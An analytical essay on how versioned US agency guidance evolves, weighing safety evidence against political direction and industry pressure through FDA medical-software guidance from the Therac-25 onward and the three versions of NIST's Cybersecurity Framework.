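# How Versioned Non-Binding Guidance Changes: Safety Evidence, Politics and Regulatory Learning

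## What non-binding guidance is, and how to tell learning from politics

In a guidance document, a government agency gives advice or explains how it interprets the law, without creating new legal duties. Guidance is a form of what lawyers call soft law, meaning norms that are meant to guide conduct but cannot be enforced in court, such as voluntary frameworks and codes of practice. Agencies often use guidance to govern fast-moving technology because they can write it quickly and replace it when the technology changes. They release some guidance in numbered versions, like software.

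Four US series have run long enough, or changed sharply enough, to show how non-binding guidance develops. The Department of Transportation has published successive policies on automated vehicles since 2016. The National Institute of Standards and Technology first published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software goes back to 1987. Each new version raises the question of whether the agency changed the text because it had learned something about safety or because someone with power over the agency wanted a different text.

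The three agencies have different powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for motor vehicles and can order recalls of defective ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards but has no regulatory powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, decides whether drugs and many medical devices may go on sale.

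### Legal status

To bind the public, a federal agency normally has to make a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It publishes a notice of the proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers and answers the significant ones, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The result, called a legislative rule, has the force of law. This procedure, known as notice and comment, is slow and expensive.

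The notice-and-comment requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not apply to guidance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes two forms of guidance. In a policy statement, an agency tells the public how it proposes to use a discretionary power. In an interpretive rule, it tells the public how it understands the statutes and regulations it administers. The FDA adds a standard disclaimer that its guidance documents "do not operate to bind FDA or the public" and that a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. NIST's frameworks fit these categories loosely, since NIST has no enforcement power and so can't tell the public how it would use one.

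Agencies can replace guidance as easily as they issue it. The US Supreme Court case *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) arose from a dispute over whether employers owed mortgage-loan officers overtime pay. In 1999 and 2001 the Department of Labor wrote letters saying they did. It revised the underlying regulation in 2004, then reversed its position on the loan officers in 2006 and again in 2010, both times without inviting comment on the new reading. A trade association sued, citing appeals court decisions that required notice and comment whenever an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, holding that an agency that can issue an interpretive rule without a comment period can also amend or repeal it without one. The justices acknowledged that a comment requirement might be wise policy, but held that only Congress or the agencies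 could impose one.

The loan-officer letters also show why it is hard to infer causes from dates. The 2001 and 2006 letters took opposite sides, though both came out under George W. Bush, the first less than a month into his presidency. The department had also rewritten the regulation between those two letters. The 2010 reversal, under Barack Obama, returned to the 2001 position, but it would look purely political to a reader who compared it only with the 2006 letter.

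The law puts some limits on changing course. In the US Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA had told them one thing in guidance and then judged their applications by another standard. The Court unanimously restated that an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons, and takes account of serious reliance on the old policy. The justices found the FDA's denials consistent enough with what it had told applicants about scientific evidence, product comparisons and type of device. They added that the FDA would have had a good reason for any change on device type, because it had evidence that young people were moving from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables. The FDA had also told companies that their marketing plans would be critical and then,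 "for the sake of efficiency", had not evaluated them. The justices sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether that error mattered.

*Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), a commentary in The Regulatory Review, argued that when an agency makes policy case by case, companies have to piece the rules together from individual decisions, which harms the rule of law. The e-cigarette ruling probably has little bearing on a voluntary framework, because the e-cigarette makers had denial orders to challenge, while a company that preferred the old edition of a NIST document would have trouble pointing to any decision against it.

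### Why companies follow advice they may ignore

All this matters more because companies often don't treat guidance as optional. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the Yale law professor Parrillo, reports on interviews with 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them 60 to 90 minutes long. Career agency officials made up 26% of the group, people in industry 48%, and people at NGOs and unions 19%. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked at one. Parrillo began with contacts at ACUS, which supported the research, and asked interviewees who else had experience with guidance. The interviews covered eight regulatory fields, with the most depth on environmental regulation and the FDA, but did not cover vehicle safety or NIST. Because the sample was built by referral, it is useful for finding out how pressure to follow guidance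 arises but poor for estimating how common that pressure is.

Parrillo traces the pressure to four features of regulation:

- A company may need the agency's approval before it can sell or build something. Delay alone can then be ruinous, so it does whatever the agency seems to want.
- An agency may inspect a company continually under rules so complex that nobody complies perfectly. The company follows guidance to build up goodwill for the day an inspector finds a violation.
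- Many companies now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers incline them to stay on good terms with the regulator.
- Enforcement after the fact can cost a great deal even when the company wins, so it pays to avoid an accusation.

Regulated parties feel less pressure to follow guidance where these features are weak. Interviewees described less pressure, for instance, in workplace safety regulation outside large firms and in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work.

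The scheme predicts that equally non-binding documents from these three agencies will have very different effects. A maker of medical software that needs FDA clearance has a strong reason to follow FDA guidance closely. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before a sale, so NHTSA's leverage over them comes mainly from investigations and recalls. NIST has none of the four levers, so its frameworks have force only if someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or another part of government, asks for them.

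The law professor Robert Anthony argued in 1992 that officials often meant to coerce companies through guidance while pretending otherwise. Parrillo accepts that the coercion is often real but finds that bad faith is rare. Officials who refuse exceptions often do so because a favour to one firm brings protests from its competitors, or because working out a reasoned exception takes staff time they lack. ACUS adopted much of this analysis in 2017 and recommended that agencies publish their reasons when they accept an alternative approach, so that other firms can use it too. It advised against a government-wide duty to take public comments on policy statements, partly because overstretched agencies might leave documents in draft indefinitely and might come to treat guidance that had gone through public comment as a substitute for regulation.

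Guidance can also loosen, as when an agency announces that it will not pursue some kind of conduct. Companies will act on that at once, without any pressure, and the people whom the law protects then have little recourse. Parrillo points out that they seldom take part in the individual proceedings where someone might ask the agency to be stricter. A pedestrian, for example, has no application pending before the agency. So a revision that drops a request deserves as much scrutiny as one that adds a request, even though industry tends to complain of overreach only about the second kind.

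### Drift and learning

Drift is the cumulative change in a guidance series' scope, requests, addressees or purpose over several versions, whatever the cause. Regulatory learning is narrower. It is a change in guidance caused by new evidence about what works or what does harm. If an agency asks manufacturers for twelve kinds of safety information in one edition and only four kinds three editions later, the series has drifted. The change counts as learning only if the agency dropped the other eight because of new evidence, such as evidence that nobody could use the information or that collecting it prevented no injuries.

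Political scientists have a standard way of classifying how much a revision changes, which is a separate question from why it changes. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, separates the goals of a policy, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. In Hall's example, the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument is an old-age pension, and the setting is the level of benefit. Raising the benefit is a first-order change. Replacing the pension with, for example, free housing and fuel would be a second-order change, because the goal stays the same. If the government now aimed to make people save for themselves, and rebuilt everything accordingly, that would be a third-order change.

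Hall applied the scheme to British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Officials and experts drove the first two kinds of change. Treasury staff adjusted taxes and spending every year based on the previous year's results, and when spending ran billions of pounds over plan in the mid-1970s, they brought in cash limits on departments. Politicians drove the third-order change, from Keynesian economics, which gave priority to employment, to monetarism, which gave priority to inflation. Failed forecasts had discredited Keynesian economics, but most British economists still held to it. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took up monetarism largely because it suited them politically, and it became policy after they won the 1979 election.

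Hall counts third-order change as learning when it comes from reflection on past experience, and argues that technical evidence can rarely settle it, because the two sides disagree about what counts as success. An agency can learn from crash records that a braking test is too lenient, but it must also decide how much risk to accept to get a technology into use sooner, which the records can't settle. We should therefore expect some political direction, meaning change caused by the priorities of elected or appointed leaders, in any long series of guidance versions, and there is a democratic case for it.

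Dunlop and Radaelli, in *The lessons of policy learning* (2018), define learning broadly, as the updating of beliefs through experience, analysis or social interaction. They sort it into four types, based on whether the problem has known solutions and whether society recognises some group as the authority on it.

| Type | Known solutions? | Recognised authority? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | No | Yes | UN decision-makers take up scientists' plan to save the Mediterranean |
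| Reflexive | No | No | Members of a citizens' jury rethink their views in open debate |
| Bargaining | Yes | No | Italy offers the EU reforms in return for exceeding deficit limits, and both sides find out what is negotiable |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Yes | A firm finds out from inspectors how strictly they apply a rule |

During a single revision, an agency might learn in all four ways, from engineers, a public meeting, haggling with manufacturers and a court order. Regulatory learning is closest to the epistemic type, though a public meeting can also turn up evidence. Dunlop and Radaelli also count it as learning when a politician discovers how to use a policy to humiliate the opposition, which is not regulatory learning. Because experts sometimes teach the wrong lesson, as they warn, a revision can follow the evidence of its day and still make things worse.

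### Three explanations and four tests

An agency may revise its guidance in response to evidence, political direction, or outside pressure (a new statute, a court ruling or industry lobbying). Any of these could be the main cause, but in practice they mix. Congress may pass a statute because of a series of accidents, and a trade association may lobby with good data.

One of Hall's cases combines all three. British banks had complained for years that official lending limits put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. In 1971 the Bank of England began to replace the limits with control through interest rates, but it did so only after concluding from its own studies that the new system would work. The Treasury then presented the scheme as a boost to competition, which suited the Conservative government. The studies proved wrong. The money supply rose by 60 percent, and lending limits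 came back in 1973.

Four tests help to tell learning from politics, though none is decisive: when the revision came, what reasons the agency gave, whether the changed passages match known incidents, and whether the change survived the next administration.

Timing is the easiest sign to check but also the easiest to misread, because drafts take a long time. A revision soon after the presidency changes parties suggests politics, while one made mid-term, soon after a run of accidents, suggests evidence. But the Bank of England's studies had begun before the Conservatives took office in 1970, and officials had designed the cash limits before the Labour government that adopted them came in. From the dates alone, both reforms could look like the work of a new government. Timing is more telling when a government reverses its own policy, because no election can explain the change. Thatcher's ministers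 set strict targets for monetary growth in 1980 and had all but abandoned them by 1985, because officials convinced them that the targets were unworkable.

A preface that cites no injuries, trials or complaints is a poor basis for claiming that an agency has learned something. The absence of such evidence is more informative than its presence, because an agency can collect evidence for a decision it has already taken. In *Impact assessment in the European Union* (2015), Dunlop and Radaelli reviewed a four-year project on the studies that the European Commission publishes alongside its proposals. They found that these studies often justified a preference that the Commission had formed beforehand or settled at the last minute. Even so, consultation brought up new problems, and the analysis improved the timing and details of the chosen policy. Evidence may therefore shape how an agency carries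 out a policy while having little to do with why the agency chose it. US agencies have a further motive to give good reasons, since a court may later ask for them.

Matching incidents is the most laborious test. It means comparing the old and new texts, marking each changed passage, and looking for crashes, malfunctions, injuries or recalls recorded before the revision that the new passage would have addressed. A close match is strong evidence of learning, particularly when the passage is specific. The lack of a match is weaker evidence against it, because agencies also learn from experiments and from other countries, and a young technology may have hardly any incident data.

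The survival test is whether a change outlasted the leaders who made it. If the other party takes over and keeps a passage it could easily have removed, the passage probably rests on something besides party preference. But a change can also survive through neglect or entrenchment. Thatcher packed the cabinet's economic committees with supporters of the new doctrine, which helped it last whatever its merits. The test can't yet be applied to revisions made since January 2025, because there has been no later administration.

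### An invented revision

Suppose an agency publishes guidance on delivery robots that travel on pavements. In version 1.0, it asks operators to issue a yearly safety report. Over the next three years, hospitals record 60 injuries involving the robots, 41 of them on kerb ramps, where the machines tend to roll backwards. In the spring of an election year, agency engineers draft a new passage on braking on slopes. The following January, a president from the other party takes office. In June the agency issues version 2.0, which includes the braking passage and drops the yearly report. The agency explains both changes in one sentence of the preface, saying that they reduce burdens and bring the guidance into line with a new industry standard. Four years later, the previous party returns to office, withdraws version 2.0 and reinstates version 1.0, including the yearly report.

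| Test | New passage on braking | Dropped request for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Politics | Politics |
| Stated reasons | Industry pressure, politics | Industry pressure, politics |
| Match with incidents | Evidence | No match |
| Survival | Politics | Politics |

The braking passage was a response to safety evidence, even though three tests point to politics and only one to evidence. The engineers wrote it before the election, in response to a pattern of injuries that anyone could see in the records. The new leadership chose the publication date and the wording of the preface. The passage later disappeared because the next government disliked another change in the same document, and withdrawing the whole document took less work than editing it. For the yearly report, by contrast, nothing points to evidence.

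The conclusion about braking depends heavily on the engineers' dated draft, however, and agencies often don't publish such drafts. Without it, the industry standard would be a plausible cause of the change, though the companies that wrote the standard may have been responding to the same 41 injuries.

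## From 1987: medical software guidance written from recall records

The FDA's early software guidance is a real counterpart to the braking passage in the invented example, because the agency had counted failures and published the counts. But the link between the counts and the advice is looser than it first appears, and the guidance's history begins with an accident rather than statistics.

### Therac-25 and the first draft policy

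The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. Two software flaws caused harm only if the operator acted within a very narrow window of time, so thousands of hours of operation in factories and hospitals had not exposed them. The Therac-20 had one of the same flaws, but its hardware interlocks blocked unsafe beams regardless of what the software did. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for nearly all of this protection.

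In February 1987 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. It rejected the company's repair plan as insufficient and demanded a hardware interlock as well as software corrections. Leveson and Turner quote an internal memo from that month in which a senior FDA official doubted that anyone at the agency could find every way the software might fail. They report that the FDA afterwards extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software.

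In September 1987, eight months after the last overdose, the FDA issued a draft policy on computer products. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the policy exempted several kinds of software from registration and from notification before sale: general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and products that left room for "competent human intervention". Companies had to notify the FDA before selling software that left no such room. The idea that a competent person can catch the computer's mistakes returned decades later in guidance on clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient.

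The policy dealt with which products to regulate, which makes it a poor match for the Therac-25 accidents, although the dates suggest it was a response to them. Nobody doubted that a radiation machine was a medical device, and a policy of this kind would not have found the flaws in the machine's code.

### From recalls to a statute

Recall data changed the law before they changed the guidance. The preamble to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) gives the history. In January 1990 the agency published a study of device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The agency attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind those recalls to design faults that better design controls might have prevented. The existing regulation, from 1978, covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation. In November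 1990 Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which allowed the FDA to regulate design too.

A later study covered only recalls due to software from fiscal years 1983 to 1991. It attributed more than 90% of the failures to design errors, and the usual error was that the company had not validated the software before routine production.

The new regulation took effect in June 1997, nearly eight years after the first study's data ended, and made validation of device software a legal duty. Congress had acted within ten months of the study's publication, and the FDA took most of the remaining time. The FDA gave recalls as the reason for its new powers over design, but it also wanted its rules to match international quality standards.

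The regulation required companies to validate software but did not specify how. The FDA's draft guidance on validation is dated eight days after the regulation took effect, and the agency asked for comments that July in *General Principles of Software Validation; Draft Guidance; Availability* (1997). So the regulation, rather than a new incident, set the timing of the guidance.

### The 2002 validation guidance

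The final text, the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, came out in January 2002 as version 2.0. The FDA defines validation as showing by objective evidence that software meets users' needs and will keep doing so. This takes more than testing, because a developer cannot test forever and most programs have too many possible paths to try them all. The FDA therefore advised companies to write down requirements first, prevent defects during design, and have work reviewed by people who did not do it. It said the effort should depend on the software's complexity and the harm it could do, not on the size of the company.

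To explain why this was necessary, the FDA cited its analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, in which it attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those cases (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after first producing and distributing it.

The 79% doesn't establish that updates were riskier than first releases, because the FDA gave no figure for how many changes manufacturers made in those years. A device in use for a decade may have one first release and dozens of updates, so updates could account for most recalls even if each one were safer than the original release. Still, the count shows that a company that validated its software only once, before launch, would miss the source of most software recalls.

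Before turning this finding into advice, the FDA's guidance explains why changes go wrong. Because software is quick to alter, managers may think it needs less control than hardware. A small edit can cause problems in a distant part of the program. The people making the edit may never have worked on the original code, so they depend on its documentation.

The FDA concluded from this that after even a small change, the manufacturer should establish again that the whole program is valid. It divided the work into regression analysis (working out what else the change might affect) and regression testing (rerunning tests the program passed before). Suppose a manufacturer changes how a pump rounds the dose on its screen, and the new rounding passes its test. Regression analysis might still show that an alarm uses the same rounded number, so the manufacturer would rerun the old alarm tests.

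A later part of the guidance turns the principle into routine tasks. The company should assess every proposed change before making it, revise its validation plan, update the affected documents, and look for the root cause of each fault instead of only patching it. It should also keep its old tests and results so that it can rerun the tests.

The advice that "software cannot be partially validated" was already in the 1997 draft, and the recall count runs to 1998, so the completed count cannot have been its source.

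The FDA explained the rewriting differently in *Medical Devices* (2002), the notice that accompanied the final text. It had received more than 650 questions and comments from 36 organisations and individuals. Many readers thought the statement required them to repeat all their tests after every change, but the agency said it had never meant this. It changed the heading from "Partial Validation" to "Software Validation After a Change" and asked for analysis followed by an appropriate amount of retesting. Comments also led it to add the advice on evaluating faults, tracking problems and updating documents. It did not mention the recall count in the notice.

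Most likely, the 1992–1998 recalls supported advice that FDA staff already believed in, and the comments made that advice more workable. The older software study is more likely to have prompted the advice, because it identified missing validation as the usual fault before the FDA wrote the draft. This is still regulatory learning, but the evidence reached the guidance mainly through a binding regulation.

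Some commenters wanted the FDA to write "may" instead of "should", and others wanted it to drop the tracing of each requirement through design and code, which they considered too complex for large programs. The FDA refused both requests and answered that tracing matters more as a program grows. It did remove "shall" and "must" wherever it was not describing a regulation.

Recall records could have supported more specific advice than the one broad lesson the FDA drew from its own 242 cases. Wallace and Kuhn, at NIST, analysed software failures that had led to recalls but had not killed or injured anyone. They sorted the failures by symptom and by underlying fault, and discussed ways to prevent and detect each kind.

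Four years and seven months passed between the draft and the final text. The FDA attributed the delay to other work: a 1997 statute that reformed the agency, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and its first performance standard for medical devices. George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton as president during that time, but the agency's explanation is about workload, and the changes it listed are technical.

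### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them. When it announced its response, the FDA said that these events included more than 500 deaths. An adverse event report records that something went wrong while a pump was in use, but does not by itself prove that the pump caused the problem.

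Manufacturers carried out 87 pump recalls in the same five years. The FDA put 14 in Class I, where there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The Therac-25 recall was also Class I. Another 70 were in Class II, where the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote.

Common problems with infusion pumps included software faults, such as safety alarms that failed, and confusing instructions, according to HealthDay's *FDA Targets Safety Problems With Infusion Drug Pumps*. The FDA found similar problems across manufacturers and types of pump. Its white paper, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, concluded that many of them appeared to come from poor design and engineering. The agency also admitted that its mostly case-by-case response to failures had not worked.

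The agency issued draft guidance for pump manufacturers in 2010, within a year of the last incident in its count. It issued the final guidance in 2014, at least nine years after the earliest reports in the count. The validation guidance had also taken about four years to get from draft to final. The delay in finalizing the pump guidance probably mattered less than it seems to, because manufacturers need FDA clearance for new pumps and could tell from the draft what reviewers were likely to ask for.

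The pump guidance is the strongest candidate for regulatory learning among the FDA's early software guidance. The agency published the incident counts, identified a shared cause and said its earlier approach had failed. Both versions came out under Barack Obama, in the second and sixth years of his presidency, so a change of administration can't explain them.

It is harder to tell whether the guidance made pumps safer. In a later summary, also called *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA judged that it had successfully carried out its planned actions, but it could have done so whether injuries rose or fell.

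### Guidance that stood still

The FDA also advises companies on what to send its reviewers when they want to sell a device that contains software. This guidance has a longer history than the pump guidance and much less connection to incidents. A first version appeared in 1991. *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996) proposed a replacement because companies were sending incomplete applications, new international standards were emerging, and the method for rating a device's "level of concern" (how badly a failure could hurt someone) had confused both companies and FDA reviewers. The FDA was drawing on its experience with paperwork and did not cite recalls or injuries as reasons for the change.

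In its 2005 edition, the FDA kept the three levels of concern and asked for more documents at the higher levels. It did not replace that edition until 2023. The 2023 edition has two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced, and the choice between them still depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do. In Hall's terms, this is a change of settings, with the same goal and instrument.

New incident data do not appear to have driven the 2023 revision. When the FDA released the draft, the head of its digital health centre spoke of advancing technology and of alignment with current standards and best practices. The background section of the final text, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), refers to the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Congress had passed the Act in December 2016,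 more than six years earlier.

The presidency changed parties three times while the 2005 edition was in use, in 2009, 2017 and 2021, and none of the new administrations replaced it on taking office. The text looks well founded by the survival test, but guidance can also survive through neglect, as the FDA's first software policy did. The agency revised the 1987 draft in 1989, never made it final, and withdrew it only in 2005. In January of that year, it mistakenly listed the draft as both current and withdrawn, and had to publish a correction. The FDA explained in *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) that software had become far more common, varied and complex since the draft, which no longer covered all the issues. By 2022 the agency had still not issued an overall software policy to replace it.

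The 2002 validation guidance is still in use too. In September 2025 the FDA issued new guidance on software for production and quality systems. This replaced section 6 of the 2002 text, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The advice on validating changes remains. In February 2026 a new regulation replaced most of the rules that the 2002 guidance interprets, and the FDA added a cover note to tell manufacturers to check the new regulation. The text itself still cites provisions no longer in force.

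Advice to retest software after changing it is still as sound as it was in 2002, and companies benefit when the expectations for an application stay the same for years. But the pump data make the long pause harder to justify. By 2010 the FDA knew that software defects were among the most common problems with these widely used devices, and it wrote new guidance for them. It did not update its general guidance on software applications, which also covered other devices with software, for another 13 years.

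## 2014–2024: one cybersecurity framework under three presidents

The FDA could count pump failures because it received reports of them. NIST has no comparable power to collect reports of cyberattacks, so it has revised its Cybersecurity Framework mainly in response to user feedback. The framework's basic structure has nevertheless lasted through the presidencies of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

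Obama ordered the framework in February 2013. The White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) opens by citing "repeated cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure" as the reason for acting. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as the power grid, whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. The order was a fallback because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the previous Congress had worked on several bills to protect this infrastructure and enacted none. According to the White House's *Cybersecurity — Executive Order 13636*, the order directed NIST to work with companies to build the framework from voluntary standards and practices that industry already used.

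### How the framework works

A year to the day after the order, the agency published NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Version 1.0* (2014). It has three parts:

- The core is a list of desirable outcomes under five headings, or functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function contains categories, such as access control, and each category contains subcategories, such as "Data-at-rest is protected". Beside each subcategory, NIST lists passages from existing standards that describe a way to achieve it.
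- The tiers describe how rigorously an organisation manages risk, from Partial (Tier 1), where it reacts informally to problems, to Adaptive (Tier 4), where it keeps adjusting its practices.
- A profile is an organisation's own selection of outcomes from the core. The current profile records what it achieves now, and the target profile what it wants to achieve.

Suppose a water company stores customer records and pump settings on unencrypted drives. Its current profile shows that it does not protect data at rest. The managers add that protection to the target profile and look in the listed standards for options, such as encrypting whole drives or keeping copies offline. They then set a budget and a deadline. They could also decide that another gap matters more, and NIST could not overrule them.

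| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2014 | April 2018 | February 2024 |
| President | Obama | Trump | Biden |
| Functions | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Categories | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Supply-chain risk | No category | Category under Identify | Category under Govern |
| Section on measurement | None | Short, on self-assessment | None |
| "Critical infrastructure" in title | Yes | Yes | No |

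### Version 1.1 and the change of president

The presidency changed parties during the first revision, so readers can compare drafts from before and after. NIST asked for views in December 2015 and received 105 responses. About 800 people attended a workshop in April 2016. The first draft came out on 10 January 2017, ten days before Trump took office. NIST then received more than 120 comments, held a second workshop, released a second draft and received about 85 more comments before publishing the final text in April 2018.

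The final text, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Version 1.1* (2018), attributes the changes to this feedback and to progress on topics that the agency had marked for further work in 2014. It does not cite any attack as a reason for the changes.

The most substantial addition was a category on supply-chain risk, the danger that an organisation takes on through its suppliers' products and services. The category was already in the January 2017 draft, so it was not a response to NotPetya, the June 2017 attack that spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and disrupted companies around the world.

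The state of technical standards explains the timing better. In NIST's *Initial Analysis of Responses to Request for Comment (RFC) on Cybersecurity Framework* (2017), one industry group recalled advising against a supply-chain section in version 1.0 because no agreed international standards existed. Another respondent wrote that standards had since matured, and NIST had published its own supply-chain guide in 2015. Past breaches also had some influence, since one respondent supported the supply-chain category because, it said, poor supply-chain management kept causing them. NIST quoted that comment but did not adopt it as its own reason.

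NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop 2017 Summary* (2017) reports that participants wanted a separate subcategory for authentication, which means checking that a user or device is what it claims to be. They also suggested one for privileged users, such as system administrators, because several recent incidents had started with such users. NIST added the authentication subcategory but not the one for privileged users.

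The first draft of version 1.1 had no subcategory on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a security flaw privately so that the owner can fix it before it becomes public. Commenters asked NIST to do more about vulnerabilities. Workshop participants disagreed over whether the topic belonged in version 1.1 or should wait for 2.0, and NIST settled on a single subcategory. The requests came before the NotPetya attack, so it can't have prompted them.

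### The measurement section

The biggest dispute was over how to measure security. The first draft, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Draft Version 1.1* (2017), had a new four-page section called "Measuring and Demonstrating Cybersecurity". It advised organisations to track their security over time through internal checks, external audits and conformity assessment (formal checks against a standard), and to relate the results to business goals. The advice extended to individual jobs. For example, an employee in charge of stored data might answer for whether protections were in place and, later, whether anyone had stolen or altered the data. Matt Barrett, who managed the framework at NIST, told AFCEA that the agency had introduced measurement "to get the conversation started".

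CyberScoop's *Business lobby pushes back on NIST Framework measurement plans* reported that business groups objected to the choice of metrics and to how public the results might be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017) generally supported the draft but focused its comments on metrics and supply chains. According to Nextgov's *Industry Urges Changes to NIST Framework Update* (2017), the Chamber worried that companies would not know how and when regulators could access their security data. Intel and McAfee thought the metrics section was too undeveloped to be useful.

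One commenter in NIST's analysis described almost exactly the pressure that Parrillo's interviewees reported. The commenter predicted that regulators would recommend the audits in their own guidance, and that this would become "a de facto requirement" because company lawyers take such guidance so seriously. A banking regulator that borrowed NIST's wording would have leverage that NIST lacks. Another commenter said that most companies feared security auditors more than attackers.

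But many respondents considered the section important and asked NIST to develop it further, and some workshop participants said it would help security staff explain risks to company boards.

By December 2017, NIST had renamed the section "Self-Assessing Cybersecurity Risk with the Framework" (*Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Version 1.1 Draft 2*, 2017). The section's final version is little more than a page long. It still allows third-party assessment, but NIST removed conformity assessment and the table of measurement types, and added a warning about "artificial indicators" of progress. The Internet Security Alliance (2018), an industry group, applauded the emphasis on internal assessment.

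Despite the timing, industry pressure better explains the removal of the Obama-era proposal for audits than the arrival of the Trump administration does, because the comments asked for the changes NIST then made, including the new name. Commenters also made the technical argument that experts did not agree on which metrics worked. But they mainly feared what regulators might do with the text, and they offered no record of harm from measurement. The new administration may have made NIST more willing to give way, but the drafts and comments aren't enough to tell.

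The new administration did cause one small deletion. NIST dropped the first draft's advice for federal agencies because a presidential order of May 2017 and other federal documents now covered the subject.

### Version 2.0

NIST had planned version 2.0 almost from the start. In its fact sheet *Cybersecurity Framework* (May 2014), it promised to work on version 2.0 with industry. At the 2017 workshop, it said it would save any change incompatible with version 1.0 for that release.

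Several features of version 2.0 go back to that workshop and the comments before it. In 2017, users asked NIST to drop "critical infrastructure" from the title because the phrase discouraged other organisations, and NIST (2024) did so seven years later. Workshop participants also proposed moving the references to standards out of the document. The references are now online, where NIST can update them often, while it changes the framework itself only "infrequently to provide stability to its users".

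The sixth function, Govern, has a similar history. It covers an organisation's strategy for cybersecurity risk, including who is responsible for what and how leaders check the results. At the 2017 workshop, a financial industry group presented a draft profile that added a function called Governance to the original five. Much of Govern also comes from version 1.1, which had categories for governance, risk management strategy and supply-chain risk under Identify. NIST says it added Govern to connect cybersecurity with the way an organisation manages its other risks.

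The SolarWinds attack may have strengthened the case for moving the supply chain category under Govern in version 2.0, but the category was already more than two years old when investigators uncovered the attack in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software and used it to enter US government agencies. NIST began the revision 14 months after the discovery, with a request for information in February 2022, according to Bonderud's *Unpacking the NIST cybersecurity framework 2.0*. The new version gives supply chains more prominence, but NIST names no attack in the preface, and elsewhere it justifies the attention to supply chains by their complexity and many layers of outsourcing.

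The case for political direction is weaker still, because NIST was already working on the update when the White House required it in March 2023. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy set a deadline of the first quarter of fiscal year 2025, as Cooley's *NIST Unveils Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* notes. NIST had already asked for information and, on 19 January, published a concept paper with its proposed changes, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024). It finished the update before the deadline.

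### Why the core survived

Five functions from NIST's 2014 framework remain in the 2024 version under the same names. NIST revised the framework twice and could have replaced the core each time, but chose to keep it. The FDA's 2005 guidance on software applications also outlasted several presidents, but partly because nobody revised it.

The framework has lasted under three presidents partly because of a statute. In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which gave NIST the continuing job of developing voluntary frameworks for critical infrastructure. A new president could have revoked Obama's order, but the statute would have remained. The Act does less to explain why the framework has kept the same core. It calls for a flexible, cost-effective approach and leaves the structure to NIST, so a new administration could have asked for a complete rewrite without breaking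 the law.

Industry's stake in the framework explains more of the continuity. Companies had supplied many of the practices in version 1.0 and then built their security programmes around it. Many of them urged NIST not to make major structural changes, according to a law firm's note, *NIST Releases Version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework with Important Changes*. They feared that such changes would cause regulators in the US and abroad, who had also built on the framework, to diverge. NIST made compatibility with version 1.0 an explicit aim of the first revision. The Trump administration wanted to please business, so it had little reason to discard a framework that companies liked. Its head of NIST, Walter Copan, praised the "public-private model" in the agency's announcement of version 1.1.

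The technical subject matter probably helped, because neither party has a distinctive position on whether companies should detect intrusions. But a technical subject can't be enough by itself. The measurement section was at least as technical as the rest of the draft, and it caused a fight as soon as companies saw a possible obligation in it. NIST's AI RMF has the same layers of functions, categories and subcategories, yet the second Trump administration ordered a revision.

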